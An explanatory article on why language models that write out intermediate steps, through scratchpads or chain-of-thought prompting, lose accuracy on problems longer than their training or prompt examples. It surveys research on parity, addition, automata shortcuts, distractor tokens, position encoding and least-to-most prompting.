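# Why language models that write out their steps failed on longer problems

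## Written steps and the test of longer problems

A language model is a program that answers a question by predicting, piece by piece, the text that follows it. In 2021 and 2022 researchers found that these models solve many more arithmetic and reasoning problems when they write intermediate steps before the answer. But studies in 2022 and early 2023 found that accuracy fell, often to near zero, on problems longer than those in the training data or the prompt's examples. The written steps had looked like the work of a person who knows how to add, but such a person can also add numbers longer than eight digits. The failures therefore raised the question of whether the models had learned a procedure or only how to imitate the appearance of written steps.

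### Transformers and two ways of setting them a task

The models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, short units such as a word, part of a word or a single digit, and represents each token as a list of numbers that its layers update in turn. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much weight each token gives to other tokens and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights. The network has no built-in way to track order, so its designers add a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the text.

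Position encoding was a weak point for long inputs from the start. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves, partly because they hoped it might extend to sequences longer than those in training. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) still listed this as an open problem, though they showed that a different position encoding could achieve it for ordinary text.

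Developers first train a model on a large body of general text, which sets its parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They can then adapt it to a task by fine-tuning or few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of that task, usually thousands or more, and changes the parameters. In few-shot prompting, the parameters stay the same, and the user puts some solved examples, called exemplars, in the prompt before a new question of the same kind. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out this distinction in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They considered it a drawback of fine-tuning that the resulting model may work poorly outside the range of its training examples.

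GPT-3's arithmetic was an early sign of trouble with longer problems. With examples in its prompt but no written steps, it solved every two-digit addition in the test, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) found a similar limit in a small case study, where GPT-3 was reliable on numbers up to 1,000 but right only in scattered cases above that.

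### The scratchpad

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) blamed such results partly on how people posed the problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when a user asks for a sum outright, it has to compute the first digit of the answer in the same number of layers whether the numbers have two digits or twenty. Without changing the architecture, they fine-tuned models to write out the steps of school long addition before giving the answer. They called these steps a scratchpad.

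To add 29 and 57, the model receives "2 9 + 5 7", with spaces so that each digit becomes a separate token. It then writes a marker that opens the scratchpad, followed by four lines:

| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | Both numbers in full, no result digits after the comma yet, and a carry (C) of 0 |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16, so the 9 and the 7 disappear, a 6 goes after the comma and the carry becomes 1 |
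| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so an 8 goes in front of the 6 and the carry returns to 0 |
| `0 8 6` | The last carry, followed by the result digits |

A closing marker follows, and then the answer, "8 6". Each middle line is made from the line above it by adding the last digit of each number to the carry, then writing down one digit and a new carry. This operation is the same however many digits remain.

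Nye and colleagues expected an improvement for several reasons. Longer problems get longer scratchpads, so the model does more computation on them. The model can also keep intermediate results in the text and look them up by attention, instead of holding everything in its internal activations. Those activations are continuous, so a slight inaccuracy can grow as later computation builds on it. Writing a result as a discrete token removes such inaccuracies. Even if the network's internal representation of a 6 is slightly off, once it writes "6" the next step starts from an exact 6. Finally, people can read a scratchpad, find the line where it went wrong and revise the format.

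For the main test, they fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on 10,000 new sums within that range and 1,000 each with nine and ten digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved the sums within the range, but models that had to answer directly failed at every size. On nine and ten digits, the direct models failed completely, while the scratchpad models had some success, which rose steadily with size. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) later put the threshold for that success at about 100 million parameters.

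There are around 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, so no model could have memorized the longer sums from 100,000 examples, and the models must have learned something more general. But the test went only slightly beyond the training range, since a ten-digit sum takes twelve lines in this format and an eight-digit sum takes ten. Nye and colleagues also noted in a footnote that a large transformer might in effect memorize the solutions to all inputs up to a certain size.

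Another experiment tested whether scratchpads help only because models see more information in training than they would from answers alone. Researchers took models that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, so the models apparently had to write out the steps while answering to benefit from them.

Scratchpads also helped on some tasks other than addition. With a scratchpad, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters improved from 31.8% to 50.7% at evaluating polynomials, and a model with about 137 billion parameters improved from 20% to 41.5% at predicting the output of short synthetic programs. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad did worse than direct answering (5% against 10%), and raising its score to 26.6% took a great deal of extra training data. The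 model could also write at most 512 tokens, and only 212 of the 500 test tasks had traces that fit within that limit. A model can therefore fail on a long problem because it runs out of room for the steps, whatever it has learned.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out their steps without further training by including steps in the prompt's examples. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example would give only the total, 11. Theirs first works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example gave only the total, the model answered 27. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3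 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Given eight examples with written-out steps, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best score then known on GSM8K, a standard set of math word problems. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation alone could explain the gain. They prompted models to replace the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps, both in this test and when the reasoning came after the answer. These results suggest that the written steps helped the models reach the answer. However, nobody had trained these models to use dots, so the test provides little evidence about what extra computation could do after training.

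They then read 50 of the chains that LaMDA, another Google model, had written before reaching a correct answer, and found the logic and arithmetic sound in all but two. Sound written steps do not show how the model produced its answer, and they cautioned that a chain of thought's resemblance to human thinking "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'". They also reported that the method helped on puzzles with more steps than the exemplars, though accuracy was lower than on puzzles of the same length as the exemplars.

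### What counts as a longer problem

Length generalization is the ability to solve longer instances of a problem after learning from short ones. Researchers call a test problem in-distribution if it falls within the range of the training data or the prompt, and out-of-distribution if it falls outside. The range here is mostly one of length, which has several meanings, so a problem can be long in one sense and short in another.

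The simplest measure of a problem's length is the size of its input, such as the number of digits in a number or lines in a program. Another is the number of steps in the solution. Long addition takes one step per digit, so the two measures grow together. In school multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so doubling the digits in both numbers quadruples the steps. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, proposed a general version of this second measure, which counts the changes applied in sequence to a starting state. Their simplest task was parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The string 00001000 has eight digits, but only its single 1 changes the running answer.

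Two further measures come from the computation graph, a diagram in which each node is an intermediate value and arrows run from each value to those computed from it. Depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent values. Width is the number of values at the same depth. For example, (3 + 4) × (5 + 6) and ((3 + 4) × 5) + 6 both need three operations. In the first expression, the sums 7 and 11 don't depend on each other, so the graph has depth two and width two. In the second, each result is used to compute the next, from 7 to 35 to 41, so the graph has depth three and width one.

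This matters because a transformer works on many tokens in parallel. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to give the final value of a variable in a short program without writing out steps, depth predicted difficulty better than the number of lines did. The models handled programs with more lines than any in training, as long as the depth stayed within the training range.

### Why length became the test

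A correct procedure for addition works for any number of digits, while a stored pattern may work only for the lengths seen in training. Tests at those lengths can't easily separate the two, because both give the right answers. Researchers who wanted to know whether a network had learned an algorithm therefore tested it on problems longer than those in its training data.

Testing models on problems longer than those in their training predates the transformer. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) called generalization well beyond the training range the "hallmark" of a learned program. They trained a network with an external memory to copy sequences of up to 20 items. It copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, and at 120 it duplicated one item, which pushed everything after it one place back. A standard recurrent network trained the same way, but without the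 external memory, failed on sequences only slightly longer than 20. They also examined where the first network wrote to and read from its memory, and could describe its copying routine in a few lines of pseudocode, which supported the results of the length test.

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a network they called the Neural GPU to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 digits, and the best versions made no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 digits. But they trained 729 versions for each result, with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few did that well. Evidently, a network could fit the training examples without learning a rule that holds at every length.

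Even passing a test on longer problems turned out to be weaker evidence than it seemed. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, studied networks that got over 99% of random additions right at lengths far beyond training. Many of them failed when a carry had to run through a long row of digits, as in 99999 + 1. In random binary numbers, the chance that a carry runs through k places is 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests practically never include a carry of more than about 20 places, even when the numbers are much longer than that.

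### Algorithm or surface pattern

A model's correct steps on short problems can be explained in two ways. On the algorithm reading, the model has learned the procedure and carries out one step with each line it writes. If it then fails on a longer problem, it has made an error in execution. For example, it may attend to the wrong digit at an unfamiliar position, or one slip among many steps may make the later ones wrong. On the surface-pattern reading, the model has learned which text tends to follow which in examples of a certain size. Its lines are correct within that range because it has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers there without carrying out the procedure that works at every length.

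The line between the two is less sharp than the labels suggest. A single step of long addition involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases. Schoolchildren also know these by heart, and nobody considers that a fault. The dispute is about whether the model connects the steps by a rule that doesn't depend on length, so that it picks out the right digits, passes on the carry and stops at the right moment.

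Later papers differ on what these failures show. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats poor length generalization as a sign that the model never learned the underlying algorithm, though that inference is disputed. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports that transformers combining a scratchpad with a different position encoding reached 98% accuracy on additions of length 100, well beyond the lengths in their training examples. This suggests that at least some of the failures had a cause that better engineering could remove.

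Evidence from before the scratchpad was also mixed. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17 of them. Wrong answers often came from failing to carry a digit, which suggests that the model was computing rather than recalling a memorized table. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) taught a model to add numbers of up to 60 digits by labelling each digit with its place value. However, no matter how many parameters or training examples they used, they could not produce a model whose addition did not depend on the number lengths it had seen in training.

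Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested models whose training text is public and counted how often each number occurs in that text. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well when multiplying by 23 as by 24. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored more than 20 percentage points higher on 24, the more frequent number. With two examples in the prompt, its accuracy on multiplication was 77.6 points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, which it did much better overall, the gap was 16.8 points. Part of the multiplication gap may arise because numbers like 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply by, but its size is still hard to reconcile with a general multiplication procedure.

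However, GPT-J answered without writing out its steps. Each step in a scratchpad for addition involves only single digits, which are common in any training text, so the rarity of a number like 23 should matter much less. Problem length was therefore the harder test for models that write out their steps.

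## Models trained on written steps

In 2022 Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models on short problems, with and without a scratchpad, and measured their accuracy on problems about twice as long. They ran the test because long examples are rare in collections of formal proofs and of solutions to mathematics problems, so a model has to learn most of what it knows about long problems from short ones.

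On these longer problems, accuracy fell in much the same way with a scratchpad as without one.

### Two tasks with a running state

In both of their tasks, a state changes step by step and the question is where it ends up. The first task is parity. To solve it in order, the model reads the bits from left to right and keeps track of whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). The scratchpad consists of these running values. For the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 it looks like this:

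| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each digit in the bottom row depends only on the digit to its left and the bit above it, so the procedure has just four cases. A 0 in the input leaves the running parity unchanged, and a 1 flips it. The last digit is the answer, which is 0 here because the string contains six ones.

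The second task, Boolean variable assignment, uses short Python programs whose variables are either True or False. The model has to give the final value of one variable. Suppose `a` starts as True and `b` as False. The line `a = a and b` makes `a` False, and `a = not a` then makes it True. If the two lines were swapped, `a` would end up False, so a model that ignores their order can't solve the task reliably. In the scratchpad version, the model copies the program and adds a comment after each line giving the new value of the variable it changed.

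Anil and colleagues wrote two sets of such programs. The "chain-like" programs have two or three variables and only combine existing values, so nearly every line affects the answer. The "diverse" programs have four to ten variables and a wider range of operations, including conditional ones.

### Accuracy beyond the training range

"Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models" fine-tuned four LaMDA models, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters, to answer without a scratchpad. For parity, the main text gives a training range of 10 to 21 bits, but the appendix gives 3 to 20. The test strings had 3 to 40 bits. The chain-like programs had 3 to 8 operations in training and up to 19 in the test. Training continued until accuracy on new problems of the training lengths stopped improving.

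All four models were perfect or nearly perfect within the training range. Their accuracy fell quickly beyond it, and the largest model did little better than the others, though it had more than 260 times as many parameters as the smallest. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

To test how well the models could follow longer programs, Anil and colleagues trained a comparison model on programs with their lines in random order. This model could not execute the programs and could use only information that shuffling preserves, such as which operations occur. On programs longer than those in training, it did about as well as the models trained on lines in the right order, so anything those models had learned about order from short programs gave them no measurable benefit.

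Accuracy within the training range was also a poor predictor of accuracy beyond it. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity data with three learning rates (how far each training step changes the parameters) and two batch sizes (the number of examples per step). All versions had roughly the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces) within the training range, but their accuracy on longer strings differed widely. Larger learning rates generally gave the best results. So the training examples did not determine which rule a model learned, as with Kaiser and Sutskever's networks.

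The versions with a scratchpad were also highly accurate within the training range, and their accuracy also fell steeply beyond it, on both tasks. Nye and colleagues had somewhat better results using a scratchpad for addition, but their sums were only one or two digits longer than the training examples, while the parity strings were up to twice as long. The two results are compatible if a scratchpad extends accuracy only slightly beyond the training range.

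In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister, Mallinson and colleagues found failures at much shorter lengths. They fine-tuned T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on the kind of written reasoning that much larger models produce. For two puzzle tasks, they trained it on 1,000 two-step problems and tested it on three- and four-step problems. In one task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a list. In the other, an everyday version of the parity problem, several people in turn either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to determine whether the coin is still heads up.

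| Task | Steps in the test | Trained on answers only | Trained on written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Last letters | 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coin flips | 3 | 13.1% | 86.7% |
| Coin flips | 4 | 73.8% | 70.5% |

A score of exactly zero on the last-letter problems suggests a systematic error, since a model that made only occasional slips would have got some of them right. Most likely, the model always stopped after two letters because every training example had two words.

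A simple calculation casts doubt on whether T5 XXL's coin-flip scores show a partial success for written steps. Magister and colleagues took the task from Wei and colleagues, whose written steps count the flips and then label the total odd or even. The two-person problems used for training only have totals of 0, 1 and 2. If each person is equally likely to flip or not, 87.5% of three-person problems and 68.8% of four-person problems also have totals in that range. A model that got all of these right and all the others wrong would score almost exactly what T5 XXL did. The paper doesn't break down the errors by number of flips, so the match could be a coincidence.

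The 13.1% score is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the model trained only on answers must have followed some rule that worked for two people and failed for three. It may have counted the people who left the coin alone instead of those who flipped it. With two or four people, both counts are even or both are odd, but with three people one is even and the other is odd. This rule would be right for two people, wrong for three and right again for four, which roughly matches the scores.

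### Counting the ones instead of updating a state

Anil and colleagues suspected their models solved parity by a similar rule. A model could count all the ones at once and then look up whether that count is odd, instead of updating a state bit by bit. Attention makes counting easy because it can combine information from the whole string in a single layer.

One experiment varied the number of ones in strings of 30 bits. Because every string had the same length, unfamiliar positions could not cause errors. Models with 422 million and 1 billion parameters trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones, then answered questions about strings with 1 to 30. A model that updated a running state would handle 25 ones as easily as 15, because it would apply the same rule to each bit.

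The models scored 100% for counts within the training range. Outside it, they did no better than chance on average, and accuracy for individual counts swung between 0% and nearly 100%. When ones greatly outnumbered zeros, or the reverse, the models tended to give the same answer every time, which is correct for alternate counts. This is strong evidence that the models depended on the count. However, these models answered directly, so the experiment does not show that the models with a scratchpad depended on it too.

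Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out in theory why networks arrive at such solutions. They studied automata, simple machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states and change state with each input. The rule can be written as

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ),

where qₜ is the state after input number t, σₜ is that input and δ is the update rule. For parity there are two states, and δ switches between them whenever the input is 1.

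Applying δ once per input takes as many successive operations as there are inputs, and a long sequence requires more of them than a transformer's fixed number of layers allows. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. A shortcut in this sense can be correct at every length, computing the same result with many operations in parallel.

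"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that updates its state after each input, using far fewer layers than there are inputs. Two updates in a row amount to one combined update, so the first layer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, the next can combine the pairs, and so on. For 100 inputs this takes about seven layers instead of 100. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. Parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even, needs only one layer. Attention adds up the ones, and a small network that processes each token separately then converts the sum into odd or even.

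The weak point is the last step, which converts the sum to odd or even. Odd and even alternate as the sum grows, and an ordinary network of this type has to learn the right answer for each sum separately. If no training string contains 25 ones, the network has no basis for treating 25 as odd. So although the parallel method is valid in principle, the network learns a shortcut that is right only within the training range.

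Experiments by Liu and colleagues supported this account. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, with strings of 100 inputs, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every one. They then trained models on 40-bit parity strings in which ones and zeros were equally likely, and tested them on strings of the same length with 5% to 95% ones. Accuracy fell as the number of ones moved away from what was common in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one input at a time and updates an internal state, stayed at 100%.

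These models were trained to output every intermediate value, meaning the state after each input. Given 100 inputs, they got nearly all of these values right with at most 16 layers, which is too few to compute each value from the one before. So a correct list of intermediate values doesn't prove that a model worked through them in order.

A scratchpad lets a model work in order but doesn't force it to. Liu and colleagues pointed out that a model can ignore the states it has already written and compute each new one from the whole input. In their tests, adding only a scratchpad did not improve results on longer strings.

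*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) later looked for these methods inside trained networks. The models had to give the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements, again in one pass. The researchers replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from another input to see which parts affected the answer. They also trained small classifiers to read the current state from each layer.

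Li and colleagues found two methods across models of several sizes and architectures, and no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in growing groups, as in the proof by Liu and colleagues. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used grouping to find the rest. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and sometimes made a large difference to how well it did on long sequences. This may partly explain why Anil and colleagues' models could fit the training range equally well but differ so much beyond it.

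### Positions, end markers and distracting input

Counting is one explanation for the failures. For the models with a scratchpad, Anil and colleagues tested three others.

Position encoding may be one reason these models failed on longer problems. LaMDA adjusts attention by a learned amount that depends on the distance between two tokens, and similar distances share one value. In the parity scratchpad, the next bit to process is always about as many tokens back as there are bits in the string. A model trained on strings of at most 21 bits never has to look back 40 tokens for that bit, so it may never learn a suitable value for that distance.

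Another factor was the token that marks the end of a text. Earlier research had found that models that learn to predict this token often stop too soon on longer problems. Predicting it also changes the representations a model learns.

They controlled for both by padding every problem to the same total number of tokens, with meaningless dashes before and after the string and the same number before and after the running parities. The relevant bit was then always the same distance away, and the end always came at the same point. Padding helped, but the models still did much worse on longer strings. They made mistakes even in the early steps of long problems, which suggested that they were attending to the wrong part of the input.

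The remaining possible cause was distractors, which are tokens that the model doesn't need for a step but may still attend to. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written 1 0 0. To write the next digit, it needs only the fourth bit of the input and the last digit it wrote. All the other tokens are distractors, and a longer string contains more of them.

Anil and colleagues trained four models on the padded format. They hid nothing from the first model, the distractors in the scratchpad from the second, the distractors in the input from the third, and both sets from the fourth. The fourth model generalized perfectly to longer strings. Hiding the distractors in the input helped more than hiding those in the scratchpad. Anil and colleagues concluded that distractors were the main cause of the failures on longer strings.

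The experiment shows that the failure depends on the presence of irrelevant tokens, but it gives less evidence about what the ordinary models had learned. With all distractors hidden, the model only has to apply the four cases of the parity rule, which don't depend on length. The experimenters had already found the right bit for it, and finding that bit is the part of the procedure that changes with length. The fourth model was also trained with the distractors hidden, so its success doesn't prove that the first model had learned the four cases and failed only because it used the wrong bit.

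Liu and colleagues placed each state directly after the input that produced it, so that the two tokens needed for the next step were always the most recent ones. They also added the position encoding of Press and colleagues, which gives more weight to nearby tokens. With both changes, models trained on 40 bits kept perfect accuracy on strings of up to 128 bits. The scratchpad of written states gave no gain without this encoding.

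Position itself also affects accuracy. In one experiment, models without a scratchpad were trained with position numbers shifted by a random amount, so that they met all the positions that would occur in the test. Accuracy on longer strings rose considerably but stayed short of perfect. Removing the position encoding had a similar effect. Unfamiliar positions therefore account for part of the failure, and for models that answer directly, unfamiliar counts are a plausible cause of the rest.

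### What later work confirmed and revised

Later experiments confirmed that transformers trained on written steps often fail to apply a method learned at one length to problems of another length. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues measured this at lengths within the training range in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026). Their models added a list of numbers modulo a fixed number, so the running total restarts from zero when it reaches that number. Parity is the case where the fixed number is two.

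The researchers reasoned that a model with one method for problems of all lengths should need fewer examples to learn all the lengths together than to learn them separately. So they found the size of the smallest training set with which a model could learn each length alone, added up these sizes, and divided the sum by the size of the smallest training set for all the lengths at once. A ratio well above 1 means that practice at one length helps with the others, while a ratio near 1 means that the model learns each length as a separate problem.

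Transformers that wrote out the running totals scored 0.28 on addition modulo 5 with up to ten numbers. Learning all the lengths together took about three and a half times as many examples as learning them one by one, as if the solutions for different lengths interfered with each other. Recurrent networks scored far above 1 when they gave the running total as they read each number. When they had to read the whole list before writing the totals, they lost most of this advantage and also failed on longer lists. Across the experiments, the models that scored high were also the ones that could handle lengths beyond their training. The measure is indirect because it relies on counts of examples rather than an examination of the networks' internals, but it fits well with the idea that the networks learned separate solutions for different lengths.

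The claim that scratchpad training fails on longer problems has needed more revision, because the outcome depends on what the model writes. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary written steps for parity failed beyond the training length, while steps in another format worked up to twice that length. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had already reported strong length generalization on parity in transformers trained from scratch.

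Parity may also be an unusually hard case. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists parity and addition among the tasks with no known program in RASP-L, a small programming language built from operations that transformers learn easily. Transformers trained on tasks that do have such a program, such as sorting, tend to work on longer inputs too. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes that a short program makes a task easy to learn, and predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn the parity of a whole string. But models also failed on variable assignment and last letters, so the problem is not confined to parity.

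The explanation by distractors has held up, but how much distractors matter depends on the task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) analysed a one-layer transformer that learns to write out the successive states of a system. They proved that the structure of the task determines how sharply attention focuses on the relevant tokens. In a counter, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, so attention concentrates on the relevant tokens, and a model trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. When the task is to follow one object through a series of shuffles, many shuffles can move it from one given place to another. Irrelevant steps then draw some of the attention, and the model can solve problems only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Experiments with a six-state counter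 and with shuffles of five objects matched the theory.

Parity is a two-state counter, so by this analysis models should do well on longer parity problems, yet Anil and colleagues' models failed on them. The likely reason is a difference in format. Every step in Huang and colleagues' problems names the variable it changes and the variable it starts from, so a model can find the next step by name. The bits of a parity string have no names, so a model can tell one 1 from another only by its position.

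The basic difficulty remained in late 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels, from variables that receive a value once to variables that exchange values. Transformers trained directly on these tasks failed to generalize to longer sequences even at the easiest level, where recurrent networks succeeded. Without special training for the test, leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easiest levels. On the third, which includes parity and other counters that wrap around to zero, their accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew longer.

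## Models shown worked examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of short problems, which can tie its method to problems of that length, whereas a prompted model sees only a few worked examples. In 2022 researchers, most of them at Google, tested how far prompted models could extend the steps in those examples to longer problems. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew longer, but often gradually, while fine-tuned models had dropped to chance or to zero. The rate of decline depended heavily on how the researchers had written out the steps.

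### From two steps to four

Wei and colleagues tested models on the two puzzles that Magister and colleagues later used for fine-tuning: joining the last letters of words, and tracking a coin that people may or may not flip. Every worked example in the prompt had two steps. The answer for "Lady Gaga" takes "y" and "a" and joins them into "ya". The test problems had two to four words, or two to four people who might flip the coin.

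| Model and prompt | Letters, 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Coin, 2 people | 3 people | 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, answers only | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 49.3% | 54.8% |
| PaLM 540B, written steps | 99.4% | 94.8% | 63.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| PaLM 62B, written steps | 85.0% | 59.6% | 13.4% | 96.8% | 91.0% | 72.4% |
| LaMDA 137B, written steps | 77.5% | 34.4% | 13.5% | 99.6% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
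| PaLM 8B, written steps | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 74.4% | 57.1% | 51.8% |

Writing out its steps raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on four words from 0% to 63.0%. That was still more than a third lower than its accuracy on two words, even though the exemplars had shown the whole method and the model only had to repeat it with new letters.

The shortcut that could explain T5 XXL's results is to judge only the totals of flips possible with two people, which are zero, one and two. A model that did this and guessed at the rest would score about 94% on the coin task with three people and 84% with four, if each person flips the coin half the time. The largest PaLM model beat both figures, so it must have judged some larger totals correctly. It had presumably learned from its general training that three is an odd number. PaLM 62B and LaMDA fell below both figures, so their scores don't rule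 the shortcut out.

When prompted, PaLM 540B scored 94.8% on three words, while T5 XXL scored 0.0% after fine-tuning. Model size, rather than prompting, could explain the whole gap, because PaLM 540B is about 50 times as large as T5 XXL. PaLM 8B, which is closer in size to T5 XXL, also scored 0.0% on three words when prompted.

The wording of the steps made a large difference even without any change in length. Three members of the team independently wrote out steps for the same exemplars. On coin problems with two people, LaMDA scored 99.6% with the first person's wording, 77.5% with the second's and 71.4% with the third's. Two team members also failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. A single failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task. These differences don't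 prove that the model was copying surface features, because some explanations also work better than others for human readers.

### Coin flips up to twenty

Anil and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because they both prompted and fine-tuned the same large LaMDA model. They turned parity into a story about a coin, in which a 1 in the string became a sentence such as "Then Ward flips" and a 0 became one such as "Then Valentine doesn't flip". They numbered the sentences, counting down to 1. The worked solution repeated each number and name, then recorded whether the coin showed heads or tails at that point.

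These steps differ from those of Wei and colleagues, whose solutions first count all the flips. A count can reach values that no exemplar contains, while following the coin involves the same four cases however long the story is. Each line also has a number and a name by which the model can find its place. (Counting up instead of down made no significant difference.)

Given examples with three or four flips, the model could write correct 20-step solutions, and its accuracy at that length was still well above trivial. Anil and colleagues called this ability "variable length template matching", meaning that the model takes the form of a solution from a few short examples and applies it to a much longer problem. The model still has to fill in each line correctly.

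The term "template matching" doesn't fit neatly into either reading of written steps. It suggests imitation of a surface pattern, but a template that extends to any number of steps and carries the coin's current state from each line to the next is already most of a procedure. For this task, the algorithm is the four cases plus the rule "continue until the names run out". If a model applies both at 20 steps after seeing examples with four steps, the remaining question is how reliably it does so.

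Fine-tuning the same model on coin stories with written solutions, but without exemplars in front of each question, raised accuracy on shorter problems and lowered it on the longest ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions that did come with exemplars, it beat the model that was only prompted at all lengths. Its error rate per step also stayed roughly constant along the solution, so mistakes built up gradually. In models fine-tuned without exemplars, the rate jumped as soon as a problem was longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues concluded that a model may learn some skills, including length generalization, better from a few examples in its prompt than from unlimited training data. They considered this contrary to the usual expectations of machine learning.

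Their second task limits that conclusion. On the programs with Boolean variables, the prompted model did poorly from the start, and fine-tuning with exemplars gave much the same results on longer programs as fine-tuning without them. They suspected that exemplars keep a model from learning shortcuts during fine-tuning only if it can already do the task from a prompt. A model that has to learn the task through fine-tuning, they thought, learns the same shortcuts as before.

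To test this, Anil and colleagues wrote the coin task in an artificial notation that the prompted model handled badly. After fine-tuning with exemplars in this notation, the model again failed on longer problems, although the calculation was the same as in the coin stories. So the method it used on the coin stories, which were in familiar English, was not a general procedure for parity, even if it extended to 20 steps. However, they regarded this experiment as a sanity check and left a systematic study of prompt styles to others.

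### Splitting a long problem into short ones

In most of these prompts, the model had to write the whole solution in one go. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) instead had the model solve a series of progressively larger problems. They tested both approaches on the last-letters task with lists of up to 12 words. Their main model was code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

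Take the list "worm, jackson, widow, car". With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model names the four last letters and then joins them all at once into "mnwr". Least-to-most prompting has two stages:

1. The model breaks the list into growing sublists: "worm, jackson", then "worm, jackson, widow", then the full list. An exemplar shows it how to do this with other words.
2. The researchers send the model the first sublist, and it answers "mn". They add this question and answer to the prompt and send the second sublist. The model recalls that the shorter list gave "mn", finds the last letter of "widow" and joins the two into "mnw". In the same way it gets from "mnw" to "mnwr".

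The examples for the second stage showed how to answer the shortest list and how to get the answer for each longer list from the previous answer. These two rules cover lists of every length. The chain-of-thought examples used the same words but solved each list from scratch.

| Words in the list | Answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
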